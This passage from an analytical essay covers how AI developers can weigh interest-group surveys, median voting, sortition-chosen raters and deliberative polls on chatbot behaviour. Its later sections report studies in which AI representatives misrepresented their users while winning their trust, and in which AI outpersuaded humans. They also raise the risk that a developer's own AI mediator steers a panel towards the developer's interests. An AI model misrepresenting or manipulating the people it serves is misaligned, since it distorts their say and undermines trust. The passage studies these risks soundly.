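If a union had used only the first wording, the analyst could guess that a balanced question would get 70%, halfway between the two results, which would make the union's figure 4 points too high. If the balanced result is equally likely to be anywhere from 66% to 74%, the error in that guess has a standard deviation of 8/√12, or 2.3 points.

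The size of the gap depends on who drafts the versions. A sponsor who wants reassurance could test two equally friendly wordings and announce that wording makes no difference. A fairer test would let the union write one version and a technology trade association write the other, provided both describe the same policy. Even then, a small gap doesn't show that the sample is representative, because the same kinds of people answered both versions.

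### The weighting formula

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a country's professional illustrators think image generators should need permission to imitate their styles. An independent survey draws 1,000 of them at random from tax records and finds 62% in favour. A union surveys its members and gets 2,000 replies, 90% in favour.

The analyst first estimates each survey's bias. For the union's survey, she expects 4 points from the wording, as above, and 6 from who joins and who replies, for a total of 10. She then estimates her bias uncertainty, τ, as a standard deviation in percentage points. She sets τ at 12 for the union's survey. For the independent survey, she expects no bias and sets τ at 3.

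The wording contributes little to the 12 points of uncertainty because uncertainties combine as squares, so 2.3 points from the wording and 11.8 from selection make 12.0. The selection figure has some support from the six comparisons by Claassen and Nicholson described earlier, in which the gaps between group members and other people with the same stake ranged from 6 to 34 points, with a standard deviation of about 11. The comparison is rough because the gaps were between averages on a scale rather than percentages, and they left out the effect of who replies.

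After subtracting the expected bias, the analyst still has two sources of error in each survey: chance and the unknown part of the bias. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up to

$$v=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\times 10{,}000+\tau^2$$

The 10,000 converts the sampling variance into squared percentage points. If the union's survey gets a share *w* of the weight and the independent survey gets the rest, the variance of the combined estimate is

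$$w^2v_{\text{union}}+(1-w)^2v_{\text{independent}}$$

This is smallest when

$$w=\frac{1/v_{\text{union}}}{1/v_{\text{union}}+1/v_{\text{independent}}}$$

so each survey should count in proportion to 1/*v*. The same rule works for any number of surveys whose errors are unrelated.

| | Independent survey | Union's member survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 62% | 90% |
| Expected bias | 0 | 10 points |
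| Corrected result | 62% | 80% |
| Sampling variance | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| τ² | 9 | 144 |
| Total variance, *v* | 11.4 | 144.5 |
| Share of the weight | 93% | 7% |

The pooled figure is 0.93 × 62 + 0.07 × 80, or about 63%. If the developer had counted all 3,000 answers equally, it would have got 81%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The pooled figure has a margin of about 6 points, which more accurately reflects how much the developer can learn from the two surveys.

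Here, the survey's small weight limits its effect on the pooled figure more than the bias correction does. Without the 10-point correction, the pooled figure would have been 64%. An analyst who cannot decide whether the expected bias is 5 points or 15 will therefore get a similar result either way, as long as she acknowledges the uncertainty.

Subtracting a fixed number of points corrects only roughly for selection, which distorts one-sided results less than close ones. An imbalance in response rates that raises support from 80% to a reported 90% would raise it from 40% to a reported 60%. The analyst should therefore estimate how much more likely supporters were to answer than opponents, then use that estimate to calculate how many points to subtract from each survey.

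### More respondents and more surveys

Extra replies barely increase the weight of the union's survey. With 2,000 replies, it has 7.3% of the weight. It would have 6.9% with 100 replies and, to one decimal place, still 7.3% with 200,000, if there were that many illustrators. More replies reduce only the sampling variance, which is already tiny next to the 144.

Several surveys from one sponsor don't help much either. If the union ran its survey five times, the same members would be answering the same question, so all five results would share the same bias. The analyst should average the five first and give the average a single τ of 12, which leaves its weight at about 7%. Treating the results as unrelated would give them 28% of the weight together and raise the pooled figure to 67%. Changing the wording or reaching different members each time would add some information, but only about the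 part of the bias that varies.

Independent surveys can share a bias too. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the final three weeks of 608 American state-level races with the results. Polls of the same race shared a bias that averaged 2.1 points for the Senate, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for president. Averaging many polls did not remove it. Pollsters tend to miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar assumptions about who will vote.

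### Choosing τ

Most of the disagreement about a survey's weight will be about τ. Changing it for the union's survey has these effects:

| τ for the union's survey | Its share of the weight | Pooled figure | Difference between the corrected results, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 71.8% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 24% | 66.3% | 2.6 |
| 12 | 7% | 63.3% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3% | 62.5% | 0.9 |

The last column partially checks the choice of τ. After correction, the two surveys still differ by 18 points. If τ were 3, that difference would be nearly four standard deviations from zero, which should almost never happen. So 3 is too low, unless the independent survey has a serious problem of its own. But the check can't distinguish a τ of 12 from one of 20. A developer's staff could move the answer by several points by choosing τ after seeing the results, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

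Election polls give some guidance on τ for an independent survey. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a typical error of 3.5 points, about twice what the polls' margins of error implied. Chance accounts for about 2 points of that, and because the parts combine as squares, other errors account for

$$\sqrt{3.5^2-2^2}\approx 2.9$$

which is close to the 3 in the example. The British Polling Council has its members publish a similar estimate with general election polls. On past form, a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the poll. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, chance included.

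Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also use a formula of the form *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ², but their τ measures only how much polls of the same race differ from each other beyond chance. They put the bias those polls share in a separate term, so an analyst who copied their τ into the formula here would leave out that bias and be too confident.

Election figures are also a poor guide to a member survey, because the 3-point sponsor lean in campaign polls was measured in surveys of voters, not of a campaign's own supporters. On policy questions, a τ of 3 may be too low for the independent survey as well, since polls on ballot measures missed the vote by an average of 7.8 points. An error that both surveys share, such as failing to mention current practice, moves both results together, so the weights stay the same but the true margin around the pooled figure is wider than the formula gives.

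### When pooling makes sense

The formula assumes that the surveys estimate the same quantity. The union's survey can be used to estimate the views of all illustrators only because the expected bias and τ allow for the difference between members and other illustrators. If the developer wanted to know what union members think, that difference would no longer be a bias, and the union's survey would deserve a weight far above 7%.

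If the 62% had come from the general public, pooling it with the 90% would be a mistake, since the pooled figure of 63% would describe neither illustrators nor the public. It would also be a mistake to pool surveys that ask different questions, as the November 2025 polls did. In either case, the developer should report the results side by side.

### How weighting invites exaggeration

A sponsor that knows the formula can withhold surveys that would hurt its case. Suppose the union had found 70% support instead of 90%. After the 10-point correction, the survey would count as 60% and pull the pooled figure very slightly below 62%. This inference is reasonable, because a survey that was expected to lean towards the union and still found only 70% is weak evidence of lower support. But the union would have done better not to release it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* describes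 a standard condition in voting theory, called participation, under which taking part must never leave someone worse off. Subtracting an expected bias can violate this condition and so encourage sponsors to release surveys selectively.

A correction based on the sponsor's identity also encourages sponsors to slant their questions. A union that expects a 10-point deduction regardless has little reason to ask a neutral question. The developer can reduce this problem by basing the correction on how the sponsor ran the survey instead. If an outside firm drew the sample at random and both sides agreed on the wording beforehand, the analyst might halve τ to 6 and lower the expected bias. The halved τ alone would raise the survey's share of the weight from 7% to 24%. The union would then gain more influence by using an honest method than by collecting another 10,000 replies.

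Respondents can exaggerate too, especially when a developer averages ratings. Suppose five groups rate how strict a consent rule should be, from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (written permission for every use). Their true preferences are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 5. If the group at 8 reports 10 instead, the median stays at 5, but the mean rises to 5.4, which is closer to what that group wants.

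The group at 8 can't improve the median by lying. Any report above 5 leaves it unchanged, and a report below 5 can only pull it down, away from the group's ideal. The economist Hervé Moulin generalised this result in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). He assumed that everyone has one ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point on either side. He described all the rules that use only the reported ideal points, treat everyone equally and never reward a false report. These are the median and variations on it in which the organiser adds fixed votes before finding the middle value. In this example, a cautious developer who added two fixed votes at 3 would get a median of 4, and still nobody could gain by lying.

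*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests median-based rules for setting numerical thresholds, such as how little bias a system must show before its developer may release it. These rules suit fewer decisions than a mean does. A median ignores how much each group has at stake, so it would stay at 5 even if the rule mattered greatly to the group at 8 and very little to the others. Moulin's result also applies only to choices along a single line. If a rule on training data covers consent, payment and credit together, a group may want strict consent only if the payment is low, and taking the median of each part separately no longer guarantees that groups will report their preferences honestly.

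A median isn't a good substitute for the weighting formula either. If 62% gets 93% of the weight and the union's 80% gets 7%, the weighted median is 62%, so the union's survey has no effect.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters could misreport their preferences to steer a chatbot. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, shows that existing methods are vulnerable to this and that even one strategic rater can do severe damage. It also proves that, in the worst case, a method that never rewards lying must perform *k* times worse than the best possible one, where *k* is the number of raters. As a compromise, the paper proposes a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines them with a cautious form of median. Under certain assumptions about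 the data, raters then gain almost nothing by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings increase.

A median protects against exaggerated answers, but not against extra participants. If the group that answered 8 brought in two allies who honestly agreed with it, the median would rise from 5 to 6, more than exaggeration had moved the mean. A developer has to control who takes part to prevent this.

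## Selected panels and deliberation as a way to refine the answers

A developer can select participants by lot, usually with quotas so that the panel resembles the population. Organisers of citizens' assemblies have long used this method, called sortition. The developer can then have the panel deliberate, giving it balanced information and time for discussion before recording its views. Both methods change the answers themselves instead of discounting them afterwards.

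### Choosing raters by lot

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used sortition to choose the people whose ratings train a chatbot. They drew on PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, because it records each rater's background. Its 1,394 raters with usable comparisons did not resemble American adults, the population the researchers wanted to represent. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. If a group made up 20% of American adults, it had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people.

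Quotas give people from groups that are scarce in the pool a better chance of selection. Suppose a pool has 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates, and a panel of 100 needs 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 5% chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 30% chance. With seven quotas, software has to find panels that satisfy all of them and hold a lottery among those panels. The algorithm makes the smallest chance any person has as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, so that people with an unusual combination of traits are not left with almost no chance. Two people with the same traits get the same chance.

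Sana and colleagues trained one model only on the ratings of a single panel from this lottery, and another on everyone's ratings, weighting each rater by their chance of selection, π. In the example, a non-graduate's ratings would count six times as much as a graduate's. Both methods average each person's comparisons first, so people who rate more comparisons don't get more weight.

On average, the two methods set the same training target. Let *L*ᵢ be the training loss for rater *i*, a measure of how badly the model predicts that person's choices, and let *k* be the size of the panel. Since rater *i* sits on a share πᵢ of the possible panels, weighted by how likely the lottery is to pick each one,

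$$\text{average over panels of }\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\text{panel}}L_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{all }i}\pi_iL_i$$

To compare the results, the researchers used the 75-clause constitution from Collective Constitutional AI, which about 1,000 Americans had helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and five versions of a small Llama model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question, repeating this five times with the answers in random order.

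| How the researchers trained the model | Raters | Comparisons | Average share of rival models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel chosen by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 61% |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 53% |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 50% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 48% |
| No training on ratings | 0 | 0 | 37% |

The order was the same for models of three sizes. In direct comparisons with the model trained on everyone, the panel-trained model won 62% of the time and the weighted model won only 52% of the time.

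Representativeness doesn't easily explain the gap between 62% and 52%, because the panel and the weights aim at the same target on average. The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The two best models also had the smallest training sets, repeated many more times. Sana and colleagues partly checked for this by cutting those models' training until their internal settings had changed about as much as the others' had, and the order stayed the same. A model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas would have been a better check, but none of the five was. The 52% is cleaner evidence because both models used the same comparisons, though the weighting also stopped prolific raters from counting for more. I think the experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weak evidence about how much quotas help.

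Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The rest were in Britain and other countries but matched American quotas for characteristics such as age and religion. A married Protestant graduate from Leeds may fill the same slot as one from Ohio without sharing their views on free speech. Sana and colleagues warn that "quotas are imperfect proxies for values".

This also limits the protection against organised groups. If 4,000 photographers joined an open pool of 1,000 people and had the same mix of ages, education and so on, a panel of 100 would meet every quota and still contain about 80 photographers. To prevent this, the organiser has to invite people drawn at random from a list that no campaign can add to, or set a quota for the profession itself.

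### How stable people's choices are

Political quotas may be no better than demographic ones at capturing what people want from AI. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, showed 1,649 American adults ten scenarios, each with two possible AI responses that favoured different values from a set of five (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity). Political identity had almost no association with which value a person favoured most (0.05 on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match). Age and comfort with technology correlated only weakly, at about 0.1, with the weight people gave to autonomy. Quotas on these traits would do little to correct a pool with too many people who put autonomy first.

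The trilemma in the title is that a developer offering only a few models cannot always both fit each user as well as possible and serve people with different values equally well. The study also helps in judging surveys because every participant saw each scenario twice, with the order of the two responses reversed. On average, participants made the same choice both times in 79% of scenarios.

The share who switched was lowest, at 11.5%, in a scenario where a user with little savings wanted to resign after a bad day, and the AI could either write the resignation letter at once or talk through the decision first. It was highest, at 26.7%, in one where a student wanted help with a paper on racial gaps in education, and the AI could either include contested research or focus on better-supported explanations.

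Mitic and colleagues interpret switching as a sign that people were nearly indifferent, not careless. People took an average of 9 seconds longer on scenarios where they switched, and scenarios with more switching also had longer response times. Someone clicking at random would probably have answered faster.

A rough estimate of the effect on the majority assumes that everyone who switched answers on the student's paper was in effect tossing a coin. On that assumption, another 26.7% of participants also tossed a coin but happened to get the same answer twice, leaving about 47% with a settled preference. Of everyone who answered the same way twice, 56.5% chose to include the contested research. Excluding the coin-tossers raises this to about 60%, so most participants with a settled preference still favor inclusion, but fewer than half of all participants have one.

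These figures cover repeated choices within one sitting, which took a median of 14 minutes, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. Opinions could change much more over several months. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel.

Most participants also did not apply a fixed ranking of values. When someone gave consistent answers to all three pairings of three values, the choices formed a circle, such as safety over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over safety, 19% of the time. Random answers would do so 25% of the time. A panel would therefore give a developer better guidance by discussing particular cases than by voting on whether honesty matters more than autonomy. The scenarios with the most switching are good candidates for discussion because many people have not made up their minds about them.

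### A deliberative poll on chatbots

A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they discuss an issue. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran one for Meta in October 2023, on how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the process:

1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions.
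2. Of the 5,476 who were interested, 3,974 received an invitation, and the other 1,502 formed a control group that would only answer surveys.
3. An advisory committee checked the briefing material, which set out arguments for and against 38 proposals.
4. Over a weekend, 1,545 people discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Each group agreed on questions to put to experts with competing views, who answered in larger sessions.
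5. Participants and controls then answered the survey again. In all, 1,108 controls did so.

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's earlier chats to serve them as well as possible, "even if the user is not informed". Opposition to it rose sharply in every country. The last two columns show the change in the average rating, where a fall means less support.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change among participants | Change among controls |
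|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 43% | 57% | −1.06 | +0.09 |
| Germany | 49% | 62% | −0.91 | −0.45 |
| Spain | 36% | 47% | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| United States | 36% | 52% | −0.97 | −0.37 |

Comparison with a control group suggests that the discussions did not cause all of this change. In the United States, the controls moved more than a third as far as the participants, perhaps because of something in the news or because the first survey had made them think. In Germany, they moved half as far, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

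Opposition among Americans rose 16 points. Support fell by 10 points and the share answering "do not know" by 6, so some of the new opponents may have had no view before. Most Americans already favoured a version in which the chatbot told users it was remembering and let them see and delete their history, and support for it rose from 67% to 78%. The control group's answers to this question barely changed. Asking only whether chatbots should remember past conversations would have missed the condition that mattered most.

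Most opinions did not change so clearly. Of 144 comparisons between participants and controls (36 questions in four countries), 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion is still worth knowing, because participants kept it after hearing the counter-arguments.

Later polls have covered other AI issues. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even a perfect random sample of 52 people would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado panel could detect only a very large majority or shift.

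### Interest groups as witnesses and reviewers

A panel of 500 people chosen by lot would probably include no professional illustrators. If the all-affected principle gives illustrators a say in a rule about imitating their work, they need another way to be heard, such as a witness sent by a union.

Interest groups can also review the panel's briefing material. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the material for balance, and some also answered participants' questions as expert panelists. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants were cautious about agents doing high-risk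 medical or financial tasks, but more open to this with safeguards such as final approval by the user. Neither summary includes percentages or shows how much opinions changed.

A developer could give such a panel an interest group's survey. Suppose 200 people are considering whether an image generator may imitate living illustrators. A union submits its finding that 90% of members want a permission rule, along with the exact wording of its questions, how many members it invited and how many replied. A technology trade association submits its own poll with the same details. An independent analyst adds a page on each survey's likely bias. Panel members can then ask the union's witness whether illustrators would accept a fee instead of a veto, or ask the trade association why its poll never mentioned illustrators' incomes.

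In this arrangement, the panel learns from the 90% figure that the people most affected probably object, and the witness explains why. Nobody has to convert the figure into a share of a pooled result. The developer should still publish the illustrators' result next to the panel's verdict, since 200 members of the public cannot consent on behalf of illustrators.

The two November 2025 polls on state AI laws show why the questionnaires matter. A panel that saw only the headlines would learn that large majorities wanted opposite things. If its members also read both questionnaires, they could see what each sponsor had left out and discuss the questions that neither had asked. The forums on AI do not seem to have tried this proposal, and its success would depend on whether ordinary participants notice such omissions without help.

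### Objections to deliberation

Organisers can slant the briefing, which could influence participants as TechNet's one-sided questions did, but over a whole weekend. Meta chose the four countries for its forum and had a stake in the answers, so the forum was itself a kind of interest-group survey. Participants in all four countries became more positive about AI, which suited Meta. But they also turned against the use of their conversations without notice, which presumably did not suit Meta. They did so even though the proposal's wording mentioned a benefit to users and no cost.

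An advisory committee helps only if it includes people who disagree. A more demanding check would have opposing groups each draft a briefing, then give each version to a randomly chosen half of the panel. If the halves reached very different conclusions, the developer would know that the briefing had determined the result.

Only about 9% of the people YouGov surveyed for Meta's forum joined the discussions. They had to want to spend a weekend talking about chatbots, and they came from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and describe the participants as highly representative, but those weights cannot correct for an interest in the subject. Comparing participants' opinions with those of the control group before the discussions is a better test, and the results are mixed. German participants initially rated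 letting chatbots use people's online activity 4.04 on average, while German controls rated it 4.98. That gap is about as large as the biggest changes in opinion over the weekend.

Organisers can reduce this problem by paying participants, covering childcare, and choosing whom to invite from a full list of residents. They should also publish the initial opinions of everyone they invited, so that outsiders can see how the people who attended differed from those who did not.

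**Confident speakers may dominate.** A barrister may persuade a room whatever the merits of her case. Stanford's online platform manages a speaking queue, encourages quiet people to contribute and intervenes when someone is rude, but it cannot make everyone equally persuasive. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three polls on this platform, organisers assign participants to rooms at random, which lets analysts measure the problem. If rooms that started out alike end up much further apart than chance would explain, a participant's final opinion depends partly on who else was in the room.

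Asking people to think privately before a discussion may also help. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested this with an AI that guided participants' reflection before they met as a group. On a seven-point scale, their opinions moved by 0.42 during the reflection and 0.55 during the discussion, compared with 0.24 and 0.70 in a control condition. The total movement was almost the same in both conditions, so the AI shifted some of the change to a stage when participants could not pressure one another, although the AI could still pressure them.

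**People's views after deliberation may differ from what the wider public thinks.** Before Meta's forum, 34% of American participants wanted a chatbot to remind users that it was a bot every time it answered. Afterwards, 19% did. In Spain, the share fell from 22% to 6%. Nearly all of a chatbot's users will never attend such a forum, and many of them may still want the constant reminder.

The earlier figure is a better guide to how users will react when the product changes, while the later one is a better basis for deciding on a rule, because participants have by then heard the arguments against their first answer. Publishing only the later figure would hide a disagreement that the developer will have to deal with anyway. If the gap between the two figures is large, the arguments that persuaded the panel are a good starting point for explaining the rule to everybody else.

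### AI as mediator, representative and persuader

Much of the cost of deliberation comes from facilitators and participants' time, and AI could reduce both. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. It looks for a statement that a divided group can accept. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how it worked in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample. Four or five people gave their opinions on a divisive question, and the AI wrote four statements meant to capture their common ground. The group ranked and critiqued these statements. The AI then wrote four revisions, and participants chose between the best of the first set and the best of the second.

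*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. That extra weight might please people who worry about small groups being outvoted, but it might also reward an organised group whose members arrive with well-prepared critiques, which the study did not test. The assembly left out expert testimony and fact-finding, so a union could not have sent a witness, and the study tested only part of what a deliberative poll does.

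*Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediators of this kind do not save participants any effort, because people still have to read, write and come back. It proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This would let far more people take part, as long as the representatives were accurate and people could tell when they were not.

A small study of household energy use gives reason for doubt. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK each build an AI agent to represent them. Participants corrected their agent's description of them, compared its answers with their own, and refined it where the answers differed. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when participants and agents separately answered a new set of questions, the results ranged from nearly complete agreement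 to nearly complete disagreement.

The errors also had a pattern. The agents resembled each other more than the people did, and they never chose "neither", though some people did. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, whenever the agent and the person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. No participant could see this pattern, because each saw only one agent. Participants had also watched their agent improve on the test questions, which made them trust its answers to other questions. Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine".

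A sample of twelve people is too small to show how common the problem is. The participants also had few settled views on energy, so some mismatches may reflect changes in their own answers, and the study involved no deliberation. Still, if a developer asked people whether their AI representative had served them well, they could report high satisfaction even though the vote was badly distorted.

Replacing people with simulations has worked no better so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the real panel's opening opinions or how those opinions changed.

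A mediator that talks to participants can also change their minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A much smaller experiment suggests that the AI's role matters. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. The experiment had only 83 participants in three groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

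Deliberation is partly meant to change people's minds, so a shift in panellists' views doesn't by itself prove manipulation. But an AI mediator could push everyone in the same direction for reasons the panel never hears. This risk is greatest when a developer uses its own chatbot to mediate a discussion of how that chatbot should behave. The developer could limit the AI to managing the speaking queue, or assign groups at random to human mediators and to models from several companies. If the groups with the developer's model ended up unusually favourable to the developer, the developer should discard those groups' verdict.
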